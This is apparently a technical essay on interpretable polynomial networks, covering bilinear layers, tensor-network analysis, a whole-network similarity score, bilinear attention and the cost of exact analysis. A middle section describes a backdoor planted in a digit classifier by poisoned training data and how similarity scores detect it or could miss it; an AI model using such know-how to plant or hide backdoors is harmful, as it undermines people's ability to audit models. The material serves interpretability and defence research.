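$$y_k = \sum_{p,q} B^{(2)}_{kpq}\, h_p h_q = \sum B^{(2)}_{kpq}\, B^{(1)}_{pij}\, B^{(1)}_{qmn}\; x_i x_j x_m x_n.$$

Each term now contains four inputs. A third layer would multiply pairs of these terms and give products of eight inputs. The degree doubles with every layer, so $L$ layers give a polynomial of degree $2^L$.

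This is a tree when drawn as a tensor network, with $B^{(2)}$ at the root, two copies of $B^{(1)}$ below it, and four copies of the input as leaves. With three layers, the tree has one copy of the last layer's tensor, two of the second's, four of the first's and eight of the input. All copies of a layer are identical, so the network stores each layer once. The deep product networks of Cohen and colleagues are also trees, but each of their leaves is a different patch of the image rather than the entire input.

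In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and two colleagues call such networks χ-nets, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable". (The χ does not refer to bond dimension.) A χ-net has a linear embedding, a stack of bilinear layers and a final linear map. It also appends a constant 1 to its input, which lets it represent the lower-degree terms that many real tasks depend on. Without the constant, every term of a three-layer network would have degree exactly eight.

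High polynomial degrees make training unstable. For example, doubling the input to three layers without biases multiplies the output by $2^8 = 256$. The usual remedy is to divide each activation vector by its own length, but that division is not a polynomial. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average length, then fold this constant into the neighbouring weights after training.

Their main example is a network with three layers of width 256, trained on SVHN. This dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers is harder than MNIST. For greyscale images of 1,024 pixels plus the constant, the global tensor has $10 \times 1{,}025^8$ entries, or about $10^{25}$, while the network stores fewer than a million numbers.

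### Inner products without the full tensor

The inner product $\langle A, B\rangle$ of two tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For two networks with the same number of layers, the tree structure lets us compute it one layer at a time.

Every hidden value in a χ-net is a polynomial in the input, so it has a tensor of its own. Let $T_p$ be the tensor of value $p$ in network $A$, and $S_q$ the tensor of value $q$ at the same depth in network $B$. We collect their inner products in a matrix, known as a Gram matrix:

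$$G_{pq} = \langle T_p, S_q \rangle.$$

Before the first layer, the values are just the inputs, so $G$ is the identity. Each layer then forms weighted sums of the values and multiplies them in pairs. Multiplying two polynomials corresponds to taking the outer product of their tensors, and the inner product of two outer products splits into factors:

$$\langle T \otimes T',\; S \otimes S' \rangle = \langle T, S\rangle\, \langle T', S'\rangle.$$

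The new Gram matrix therefore depends only on the old one and the weights of the current layer. If each layer computes $P\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big)$,

$$G_{\text{new}} = P_A \Big[ \big(W_A G\, W_B^{\top}\big) \odot \big(V_A G\, V_B^{\top}\big) \Big] P_B^{\top}.$$

After the last layer, the trace of $G$ is $\langle A, B\rangle$. At width 256, the Gram matrix never has more than 65,536 entries inside the network. Calculating $Z$ for a matrix product state works the same way, with one small matrix holding the result of all the sums so far.

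This version still treats $x_1 x_2$ and $x_2 x_1$ as different. As with a single interaction matrix, we have to symmetrise, which replaces the expression in square brackets with

$$\tfrac12\Big[ \big(W_A G W_B^{\top}\big) \odot \big(V_A G V_B^{\top}\big) + \big(W_A G V_B^{\top}\big) \odot \big(V_A G W_B^{\top}\big) \Big].$$

We can check this on the two earlier ways of computing $x_1 x_2$. Layer $A$ multiplies the inputs in one hidden unit, and layer $B$ takes the difference of two squares. The symmetrised formula gives $\langle A, A\rangle = \langle B, B\rangle = \langle A, B\rangle = \tfrac12$, so the cosine similarity of the two tensors is 1. Without the formula's second term, the cosine would be 0.71, even though the layers compute the same function. The weights can't be compared directly, because the layers have different numbers of hidden units.

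### Ranking directions by their effect on the output

The SVD of a single layer shows which of its output directions are large, but not whether later layers use them. Suppose the first layer outputs $100\,x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and the second layer gives the first of these zero weight. An SVD of the first layer would rank $x_1^2$ far above $x_2^2$, although $x_1^2$ has no effect on the network's output.

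Dooms and colleagues developed ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), an algorithm for χ-nets that ranks directions by their contribution to the global tensor.

Orthogonalisation starts at the input and moves towards the output. At each layer, the algorithm flattens the layer's tensor into a matrix and factors it as $RQ$, where the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length one. It keeps $Q$ as the new layer and multiplies $R$ into both inputs of the layer above. This change of gauge brings the tree into a canonical form, like that of a chain, in which the final map holds everything that is not orthogonal.

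Diagonalisation works back down through the layers. At each link, the algorithm computes the Gram matrix of the network with itself, leaving that link open. The layers below are orthogonal and cancel to the identity, so only the layers above contribute to the matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions at the link, and each eigenvalue is the share of the global tensor's squared norm that passes through its direction. All copies of a link give the same result, so the algorithm needs only one calculation per layer.

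Truncation then drops the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. An unfolded tree with $L$ layers has $2^{L+1} - 1$ links, or 15 for three layers. If the eigenvalues dropped at each link add up to at most $\varepsilon^2/(2^{L+1} - 1)$ of that link's total, the relative error in the global tensor is at most $\varepsilon$. The paper states this condition for the squares of the eigenvalues, which is too lenient. With one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, dropping the hundred removes half the total but only 1% of the sum of squares. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss for future work.

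The running time grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of the width.

### What ODT found in a digit classifier

The three-layer SVHN network was about 85% accurate. Dooms and colleagues removed about 70% of its internal dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. They also calculated an effective dimension for each link, which measures how many directions account for most of the weight.

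| Link | Separate SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The simple structure appears only when the algorithm considers the whole network, not in any single layer. ODT ranks directions without using any images, so it matters that the accuracy test supported the ranking on real photographs for this task.

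The first two layers were almost linear. About 90% of the norm of their interaction matrices came from products with the constant 1, which leave a value unchanged. The third layer did most of the multiplying. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the leading eigenvector for each digit in the last layer back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The resulting pictures looked like digits. Secondary eigenvectors showed strokes, and negative ones showed strokes that would turn one digit into another, such as the stroke that closes the top of a 5 and makes it look like a 9.

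These pictures are about as clear as those Pearce and colleagues obtained from single layers, but they are weak evidence that the method can explain a deep computation. A χ-net with one bilinear layer reached 83.8% on the same dataset, compared with 85.4% for three layers, so the extra depth barely helped. ODT correctly showed that the network made little use of it. Dooms and colleagues expect interactions between layers to be more complex and harder to interpret in deeper models. ODT's directions can also blend overlapping concepts, as the eigenvectors of a single layer do.

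### Attention as a product of two patterns

Attention needs a similar change before a transformer can become a tensor network. An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for each position in the text. In the standard form, which Tarasov and colleagues also use, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

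where $d$ is the length of the vectors. This operation is called softmax, and both the exponential and the division take it outside what a tensor can describe.

The bare score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is no problem, since it is linear in the activations at each of the two positions. A table of these scores is a linear attention pattern. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trains two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two patterns entry by entry:

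$$\alpha_{ij} = (q_i \cdot k_j)\,(q'_i \cdot k'_j).$$

As usual, the head then sums $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ over all positions $j$, where $v_j$ is a linear function of the activations at position $j$. The result is a polynomial of degree five, with two factors from position $i$ and three from position $j$. Composing two such layers gives a polynomial of degree 25.

The product lets a head detect two things at once, because a weight is large and positive when both scores are high. But the weight is also large and positive when both scores are strongly negative, and negative when their signs differ. Unlike softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1, bilinear weights can't be read as shares of attention. They are also spread over more positions, as Riggs (2026) notes in *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*.

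The product of two patterns is itself a linear pattern between longer vectors, because

$$(q_i \cdot k_j)(q'_i \cdot k'_j) = (q_i \otimes q'_i) \cdot (k_j \otimes k'_j).$$

This identity can make bilinear attention faster on long texts, but it also limits the attention pattern's rank to $d^2$, a limit that softmax attention doesn't have. With $d = 64$, the limit is 4,096. In a text with more positions than that, a bilinear head can't make every position attend only to itself, because that pattern has full rank.

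In practice, Riggs also normalised the queries and keys. This operation is not polynomial, so a small part of those models lies outside the tensor network and an exact analysis would not cover it.

### A similarity score for whole networks

Once we can compute inner products between networks, we can also compute a cosine similarity. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this tensor similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle A, A\rangle\,\langle B, B\rangle}},$$

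with each layer symmetrised as above. The calculation uses no data. Reordering the hidden units or changing the gauge has no effect on the score, because neither changes the global tensor.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score equals 1 only if one tensor is a positive multiple of the other. The two networks then compute the same function up to a positive factor, for every input. In a classifier, this factor changes the confidence but not the top-ranked class, since scaling up all the outputs pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing their order.

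For a single bilinear layer, the converse also holds, so two layers that compute the same function always score 1. We can also restrict the comparison to one output. In a digit classifier, for example, comparing only the interaction matrices for the digit 9 gives what Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call a slice.

### Agreement on random inputs

The score also has a meaning in terms of behaviour. Suppose we feed two single-layer networks the same random inputs, with every entry drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If their symmetric interaction matrices are $A$ and $B$, the average product of their outputs is

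$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^{\top} A x)(x^{\top} B x)\big] = 2\,\langle A, B\rangle + \mathrm{Tr}(A)\,\mathrm{Tr}(B).$$

The first term is the plain inner product. The second appears because outputs that are usually positive agree to some extent even if they depend on different inputs. For example, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have a plain similarity of 0, but a similarity of 1/3 when measured by average agreement on Gaussian inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define a second version of their score, the Gaussian metric, that includes the second term. For single layers, both versions equal 1 for exactly the same pairs of networks.

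An average like this is hard to compute for an ordinary network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a way to estimate the average output of a randomly initialised feed-forward network on Gaussian inputs without running it. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than random sampling, but it is not exact, unlike the formula above for a bilinear layer.

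Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the link holds for other kinds of input by training small bilinear layers to find the second-largest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine distributions. The correlation between the tensor score and the measured agreement between outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where the fourth number was always −10, because the layers then had many weights that hardly affected the answer but still counted towards the score.

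That exception is the case most like real data. In MNIST, the pixels near the edge are almost always black, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a network trained on images will have many weights that rarely matter. In six of the other cases, the layers also performed poorly, with accuracies of about 50% or less, mainly because a bilinear layer without biases can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$.

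### Deep networks with the same function and different scores

In a deep network, the link to Gaussian inputs is only approximate. For terms of degree four, the exact formula is

$$24\,\langle A, B\rangle + 72\,\langle \tau A, \tau B\rangle + 9\,\langle \tau^2 A, \tau^2 B\rangle,$$

where $\tau$ sets two input indices equal and sums over them. It assumes that the tensors are fully symmetric, so that all four inputs can swap places. But full symmetrisation would break up the tree, and the global tensor would then have to be written out. The appendix by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore symmetrises each layer separately, and the recursion it gives for bilinear layers leaves out the terms with $\tau$. They describe the recursive calculation as a very tight approximation.

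Symmetrising layer by layer covers only some of the possible rearrangements. With two layers it covers 8 of the 24 orderings of the four inputs, and with three layers 128 of 40,320. As a result, two deep networks can compute the same function and still get a low score. Consider two ways of computing $x_1^2 x_2^2$:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Network $A$ | $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ | multiplies them |
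| Network $B$ | $x_1 x_2$ | squares it |

The networks give identical outputs for every input, so they agree perfectly on Gaussian inputs. Yet the first Gram matrix between them contains only zeros, because $x_1 x_2$ is orthogonal to both $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. The recursion therefore gives a score of 0.

This example is contrived, and trained networks may seldom be this extreme. But it shows that a score below 1 doesn't prove that two deep networks compute different functions, although a score of 1 still proves that they compute the same one. Some other polynomial networks avoid this problem. According to *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026), if every neuron applies a typical polynomial of high enough degree, two networks with the same function must have the same weights up to the order of their neurons, provided that neither has inactive or duplicate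 neurons. This result doesn't cover bilinear layers, which only multiply pairs.

A low score for networks $A$ and $B$ could even be useful to someone who cares about the steps of a computation, since the two networks reach the same answer by different steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat comparing those steps as a separate problem and ask whether two models share an interpretation. Tensor similarity wasn't designed to answer that question, and two networks with different hidden steps can also score 1.

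### Forgetting a digit and learning to add

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score by following networks through training. Their first three experiments used networks with a single bilinear layer, which avoids the problems that depth causes for the score.

In the first, they trained an SVHN classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and then added the remaining digits one at a time. Next they removed the 9s from the training data, which made the network forget them, and finally they put the 9s back. Tensor similarity showed that the network trained without 9s had become similar to the version from before it learned the digit. The change was almost entirely in the slice for 9. As a control, they continued training on unchanged data, and that slice stayed in the same group as before. Raw weights and outputs showed a much weaker pattern.

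They also tried to locate this knowledge using a different network. They trained a second classifier from another random start on different images, and used subtraction to find how its tensor changed when it learned the digit 9. The first network's similarity to this change fell when that network forgot the digit and rose when it relearned it. This shows that the similarity score can pick out the same ability in two networks with unrelated weights.

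The second experiment used addition modulo 113, in which 60 + 60, for example, gives 7. Networks often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they learn a rule that works on new ones, a delay called grokking. The rule they learn typically represents numbers as waves of various frequencies, and a bilinear layer can combine waves by multiplication:

$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b.$$

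The tensor scores divided training into three periods, corresponding to the random start, memorisation and the final solution. They also kept changing as the network adjusted its frequencies. Researchers already understand this task well, so these results show that the scores track real changes in the algorithm.

### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues took a trained SVHN classifier and continued training it on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as a 9. Its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

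The comparison uses checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from before and after the attack. The separation is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period, minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods.

| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit-9 slice | 0.43 |
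| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Testing with the trigger worked best, but tensor similarity did better than every method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Choosing the digit-9 slice also takes inside knowledge, but less, since an investigator could compute all ten slices and look for the one that changed most. The slice for 4 changed too, possibly because 4 and 9 look alike.

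The test was easier than finding a backdoor in practice. It required checkpoints from before the attack, which someone who receives only the finished network doesn't have. It also used the known date of the attack to divide the checkpoints into two groups. A drop in similarity shows only that the network has changed, and any further training changes a network. Detecting an attack would therefore require a threshold based on how much harmless training lowers similarity.

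### Why a high score does not rule out an attack

Suppose an investigator does have a trusted copy of a network, and a suspect version scores 0.998 against it. The suspect version could still behave very differently on some inputs. Let the trusted network add up the squares of 1,024 inputs, and let the suspect one do the same except in one direction $v$ of length one, where it subtracts instead:

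$$f(x) = x^{\top} x, \qquad g(x) = x^{\top}\big(I - 2vv^{\top}\big)x.$$

The plain score is $1{,}022/1{,}024 \approx 0.998$, and the score based on Gaussian inputs is 0.999996. But for any input along $v$, the networks give exactly opposite outputs. Random inputs almost never point mostly along one given direction out of 1,024, so this disagreement barely affects an average over them, although an attacker would choose such an input on purpose.

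The score limits how much the outputs can differ, but here the limit is $2\lVert x\rVert^2$, twice the trusted network's own output, which is too loose to rule out a change of sign. The limit is small only when the score is extremely close to 1, and the score must be even closer for networks with many inputs.

Proving that no small change to an input can alter the answer is a separate problem. For a polynomial classifier, it means finding the point nearest the input where two classes have equal scores. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) finds this point exactly by solving a system of polynomial equations. The method starts from an easier system with known solutions, gradually changes it into the target system, and tracks every solution along the way. The distance from the input to the nearest real-valued solution is the distance to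 the decision boundary, which guarantees that no smaller change can alter the classification of that input. However, the number of solutions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the calculation has to be repeated for each new input.

Averages over Gaussian inputs are also a poor guide to typical behaviour in deep networks, because they can depend mostly on extreme inputs. For example, a three-layer χ-net can contain terms such as $x_1^8$, and more than half of the average of $(x_1^8)^2$ comes from values of $x_1$ beyond 4 or −4, which occur about once in 16,000 draws. Gaussian inputs are even less representative for a language model, because a random vector doesn't correspond to any word. Starting the recursion from the covariance of real data instead of the identity would give more weight to common directions, but the score would then depend on the data.

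### A small language model

The last experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, no feed-forward layers and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 4 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. To keep the model close to a polynomial, they normalised each text by a single number, computed from its first token just before the final map.

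They saved 101 checkpoints during training and compared them using five measures. The model kept getting better at predicting common short sequences of tokens throughout this period. Tensor similarity divided the training into several periods with sharp transitions between them. The other four measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

One of those four was the agreement between outputs on Gaussian inputs, which tensor similarity is supposed to approximate. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The normalisation, the missing terms in the recursion and a few extreme inputs could each contribute. With two layers, some of the transitions could also be changes in how the model computes its outputs that barely affect them.

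They did not investigate what the model had learned at each transition, so the periods have no independent check of the kind available for the forgotten digit and modular addition. The experiment shows that the calculation is practical for a small transformer, but understanding what the tensors contain is much harder. In *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, Riggs, who worked on tensor similarity, reports struggling to reverse-engineer a language task and even some toy algorithms in tensor networks, and being unable to interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small.

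## Do networks restricted to polynomials perform as well as standard ones?

Small language models built almost entirely from polynomial operations perform within a few per cent of standard ones. Using bilinear feed-forward layers reduces performance very little, while softmax attention is harder to replace. But the models compared are much smaller than those in wide use, and a small loss in performance can matter a great deal at scale.

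### Feed-forward layers

The gated layers in most current language models come from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), which compared eight kinds of feed-forward layer in the same transformer, including ReLU, SwiGLU (a layer with a Swish gate) and a bilinear layer. Gated and bilinear layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameters and computation equal. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of web text.

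*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with models of 223 million parameters. Shazeer co-wrote it and both studies used the same code library, so it isn't an independent replication. Pearce and colleagues ran a smaller test on children's stories, with 6-layer models of about 30 million parameters. In the table, a lower loss means the model gave the correct text a higher probability. Losses in different rows are not comparable.

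| Study | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | 1.677 | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Fedus and colleagues | 1.838 | 1.798 | 1.789 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal data | not tested | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal time | not tested | 1.337 | 1.336 |

In the first two studies, the bilinear layer achieved 71% and 82% of the improvement from ReLU to SwiGLU. Most of the benefit of gated layers therefore seems to come from the multiplication, which a tensor can describe. Scores on later tasks were noisier. In Shazeer's tests, the bilinear model scored between ReLU and SwiGLU on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but scored highest of all eight models on exact answers to reading questions. In the later study, it was slightly worse than ReLU at translating English into German.

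When both models trained on the same amount of children's stories, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss after 6% less training. When they trained for the same amount of time, the difference almost disappeared, because the bilinear model skips the gate function and so trains faster. Pearce and colleagues note that better-optimised code could change this. Timings from Fedus and colleagues suggest it would, since their bilinear model ran only 1.7% more steps per second than SwiGLU, too little to make up for a 6% difference in data.

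Converting an existing model has reduced performance more so far. TinyLlama's loss rose by about 0.05, which makes its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 5% higher. But Pearce and colleagues had one graphics card, tried a single schedule, and used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training, so the eventual drop in performance is probably smaller.

### Small gaps in large models

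*Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest, in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU had a lower training loss, by a margin that grew with model size and reached 1%. The paper estimates that this could amount to 20–25% faster pretraining, although SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower.

Neither of these layers is bilinear, so we can't infer from the result how a bilinear layer would perform at that size. However, with equal data, the bilinear losses in the table are 0.5–1.2% higher than SwiGLU's. If a similar gap persisted in a large model, the disadvantage could be far larger than the 6% measured on children's stories.

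There is also a theoretical reason why gates might matter more as models grow. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, studied how quickly the error falls as parameters are added to a layer with one input that fits a smooth curve. A unit with a ReLU gate is zero on one side of a threshold and quadratic on the other, so a layer of them can fit the curve with many quadratic pieces. Doubling the parameters divides the error by eight, compared with four for an ordinary ReLU layer, which fits straight pieces. Experiments on one curve closely matched these rates.

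A bilinear layer doesn't share this advantage. Without the gates, all the pieces merge into one:

$$\sum_i D_i\,(G_i x + g_i)(U_i x + u_i) = a x^2 + b x + c.$$

However many units the layer has, it can only produce a single parabola.

This limit is much weaker with many inputs. The quadratic functions of 512 inputs form a space of 131,328 dimensions, and the bilinear layers trained on children's stories had only 2,048 hidden units, so with more units they could still have represented more functions. Stacking layers also raises the degree of the polynomial. Queiruga's other tests used small regression problems with up to eight inputs. In one, which predicted California house prices, the gated layer's error fell no faster than the ReLU layer's. The theory gives a reason to test bilinear layers at scale, but it doesn't predict how well a language model would perform with them.

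### Polynomial networks for images

Π-nets, introduced in 2020, are networks whose output is a high-degree polynomial of the input. In a simple version, each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a new linear map of the original input, which raises the degree by one. Π-nets produced good results on images, graphs and audio without activation functions, but their best results in image generation and face verification came from versions that added activation functions.

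*Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks* replaces the blocks of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with polynomials of degree two, three or four. ResNet18 has eight blocks, so even blocks of degree two can give the whole network a degree of $2^8 = 256$. Without activation functions, both Π-nets and a newer design reached high accuracy on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

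Earlier polynomial networks did worse than modern architectures on harder image benchmarks, but *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* reports that this gap has closed. Its PolyNeXt models use polynomial versions of standard modules instead of a custom architecture. They match or exceed comparable models with activation functions on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, and on a test of labelling each part of a scene. They also outperform earlier polynomial networks while using less computation.

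This is strong evidence that image recognition doesn't need activation functions. But removing them doesn't always make a network polynomial, because many modern designs also include normalisation.

### A language model with both replacements

In January 2026, Riggs tested what happens when both the feed-forward layers and the attention are bilinear. Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and compared how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The models covered every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with softmax or bilinear attention.

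The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. Bilinear attention had a small cost, and the version with both replacements needed about 4% more batches than the standard model. Riggs's own estimate of the real difference ranges from 15% worse to 10% better, for several reasons:

- The second set of queries and keys gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters.
- Softmax attention ran much faster because it had specialised code. Riggs assumed equal time per step, so the 4% refers to data and not to measured time.
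- The training recipe came from a project that had tuned it for softmax attention.
- Riggs expects that more efficient forms of polynomial attention exist.

In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor versions did much worse. Riggs thinks this was because the training recipe was overfitted to softmax models of that size, not because tensor versions improve faster with size. Riggs also tried differential attention, a published variant that is supposed to need about 36% fewer tokens than softmax, and it did about 100% worse, which shows how much such settings can matter.

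Fedus and colleagues found that most of the transformer modifications they tested did not improve performance in a shared setting, and they recommend trying any new one in several unrelated codebases. Riggs's experiment used one codebase and one model per combination, so it can't distinguish a true penalty of 4% from no penalty or a penalty of 10%. It does make a very large penalty unlikely at this model size.

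Nobody knows how much performance would fall without the normalisation of queries and keys, which keeps these models from being exact tensor networks.

### Attention in linear time

Softmax attention compares every position in a text with every earlier one. For $n$ tokens and a head dimension of $d$, the work grows as $n^2 d$. Bilinear attention can avoid these comparisons, because the product of its two scores is also a single dot product between the longer vectors $\tilde q_i = q_i \otimes q'_i$ and $\tilde k_j = k_j \otimes k'_j$, which have $d^2$ entries each. The head's output at position $i$ is then

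$$\sum_{j \le i} (\tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j)\, v_j = S_i\, \tilde q_i, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i\, \tilde k_i^{\top}.$$

The matrix $S_i$ summarises all the text so far in $d \times d^2$ numbers, however long the text is. Updating and using it takes about $d^3$ operations per token, so the total for $n$ tokens grows as $n d^3$, which is linear in $n$. Softmax has no exact equivalent, because the exponential contains powers of every degree and would need infinitely long vectors.

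The linear method takes fewer operations when $n$ is greater than $d^2$, which is 16,384 tokens for a head dimension of 128. (Riggs's post gives about 1,600, which is a mistake.) At a million tokens, the linear method needs about 61 times fewer operations.

The same vectors cause the rank limit of $d^2$. Before later positions are masked out, the table of all attention weights is the product of an $n \times d^2$ matrix and a $d^2 \times n$ matrix, so its rank can't exceed $d^2$. An $n \times n$ table can't have a rank above $n$ anyway, so the limit only matters when $n > d^2$, which is also when the linear method saves operations.

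The limit is also visible in the fixed size of $S_i$, which holds about 2.1 million numbers per head when $d = 128$. A softmax head instead stores a key and a value for every token, or 256 numbers per token, so it stores more than $S_i$ after 8,192 tokens. On longer texts, a softmax head can keep details that a bilinear head has to compress.

Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, measured the speed of squared attention, the special case in which both sets of queries and keys are the same. With 65,536 tokens, it ran 3.3 times as fast as FlashAttention, a highly optimised program for softmax attention, at a head dimension of 64, and 8.6 times as fast at 32. The formulas above predict ratios of 16 and 64. At a head dimension of 128 they predict a ratio of only 4, so there may be no real gain at that length.

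### Longer texts and larger models

Squared attention fell further behind softmax as texts got longer when Kumar, Buckman and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on texts of 256 to 8,192 tokens, in *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers*. Raising the scores to the fourth power narrowed the gap, but increased the size of the summaries for the whole model from 39 MB to 14 GB.

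Letting the model erase old information closed the gap. At every token, the model multiplies its summary by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input. But that number comes from a sigmoid function, which isn't a polynomial, so a tensor can no longer describe the model.

Gelada and colleagues used similar gates and also divided the attention weights by their sum. On texts of 65,536 tokens, their squared attention reached a lower loss than softmax for the same amount of computation. They note that such long texts were not the best use of computation on their data, and they expect softmax to overtake squared attention with enough training.

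The largest model of this kind, Manifest AI's *Brumby-14b-base*, has 14 billion parameters and uses "power retention" layers in place of attention. It scored lower than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B on ARC, a set of science questions (89% compared with 94%), but higher on mathematics problems (88% compared with 84%). Manifest AI, where Gelada and Buckman work, started from Qwen3's trained weights, so much of Brumby's ability comes from a model with softmax attention. The rest of Brumby's architecture is a familiar transformer design, so its results don't show how well a network made only of polynomials would do.

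Nobody seems to have tested fully polynomial language models near this size or published scaling laws for them. Leading companies generally don't disclose their models' sizes, but even Qwen3-14B, a fairly ordinary open model, is about 30 times as large as the ones Riggs trained. According to Featherless' *Qwen3-14B-Base* (2026), it was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. That is over 1,000 times as many as Pearce and colleagues used for their largest bilinear model trained from scratch.

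### Is a less capable model worth having?

Riggs doubts that anyone would use tensor networks for the most capable models if they scaled, say, 50% worse, but thinks they could still be valuable. A powerful but unreliable model is fine for tasks where failure does little harm, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but reliability matters more than general ability for tasks such as driving a car. A company could train a small tensor network for one task that needs reliability, or train it to imitate a larger model. Riggs argues that if people could understand these models well enough to make them very reliable, the models might attract investment away from less reliable general systems.

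The obvious objection is that nobody uses bilinear models, and studying them can't explain the gated models in use. Even if the two are equally capable, analysing a bilinear model can't show why a gated model gave dangerous advice.

Riggs responds that the architectures are similar, since SwiGLU differs from a bilinear layer by a single function. Bilinear models are therefore sensible to use for developing methods and testing ideas about how networks learn. The similarity is weaker for attention, because bilinear attention weights can be negative and are spread over more positions. Attention circuits found in a tensor network may therefore have no close counterpart in a standard model.

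The case for small, specialised models doesn't depend on this similarity, because a 15% higher training cost would be acceptable for a car's control system that engineers could fully understand. That understanding is still missing, since Riggs had difficulties even with a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The transformer that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared as a whole tensor network is about 170 times smaller than the ones Riggs trained, and more than two thirds of its 2.9 million parameters only convert tokens to vectors and back.

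## Where does the cost of exact analysis become too high?

Running a polynomial network takes about as much computation as running an ordinary network of the same size. With 12 bilinear layers, each with 512 inputs, 512 hidden units and 512 outputs, processing one input takes about 9.4 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a phone. Exact analysis is harder because it has to cover every possible input, not just one. Each output of this network could have about $10^{696}$ terms when written out as a polynomial.

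Some questions about all inputs take little more computation to answer than running the network, but no computer could answer others. Four things increase the computation needed: loops in the tensor network, strong dependence between distant inputs, the search for a shortest decomposition, and depth.

### Loops

Cutting any link of a chain or a tree splits it in two, so we can sum up everything on one side and keep only a small tensor for the link. In a network with loops, cutting one link may leave the two sides joined elsewhere.

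A single loop does little harm. Suppose three bits must satisfy three conditions: at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$, and at least one of $x_3$ and $x_1$. The matrix $C$ has a 1 for each allowed pair and a 0 for the forbidden pair. Joining three copies in a ring gives

$$\mathrm{Tr}(C^3) = \mathrm{Tr}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^3 = \mathrm{Tr}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 4,$$

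which is the number of solutions: 110, 101, 011 and 111.

The same construction works for any logical formula. Each condition becomes a tensor of zeros and ones, and each variable becomes a tensor that passes the same bit to every condition that uses it. Contracting the network adds 1 for each assignment that meets all the conditions, so the result is the number of solutions. A fast method for contracting arbitrary tensor networks would also count the solutions of any formula quickly, which makes contraction #P-hard.

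In *The computational complexity of PEPS*, Schuch, Wolf and colleagues proved that contraction remains #P-hard even on a flat square grid with a bond dimension of only 2. Their proof encodes a quantum circuit in the grid. The circuit evaluates a formula on all assignments at once, and an average computed from the grid gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

When we contract a grid row by row, we have to keep an index for every link to the next row. With 100 columns and a bond dimension of 2, the intermediate tensor has $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$.

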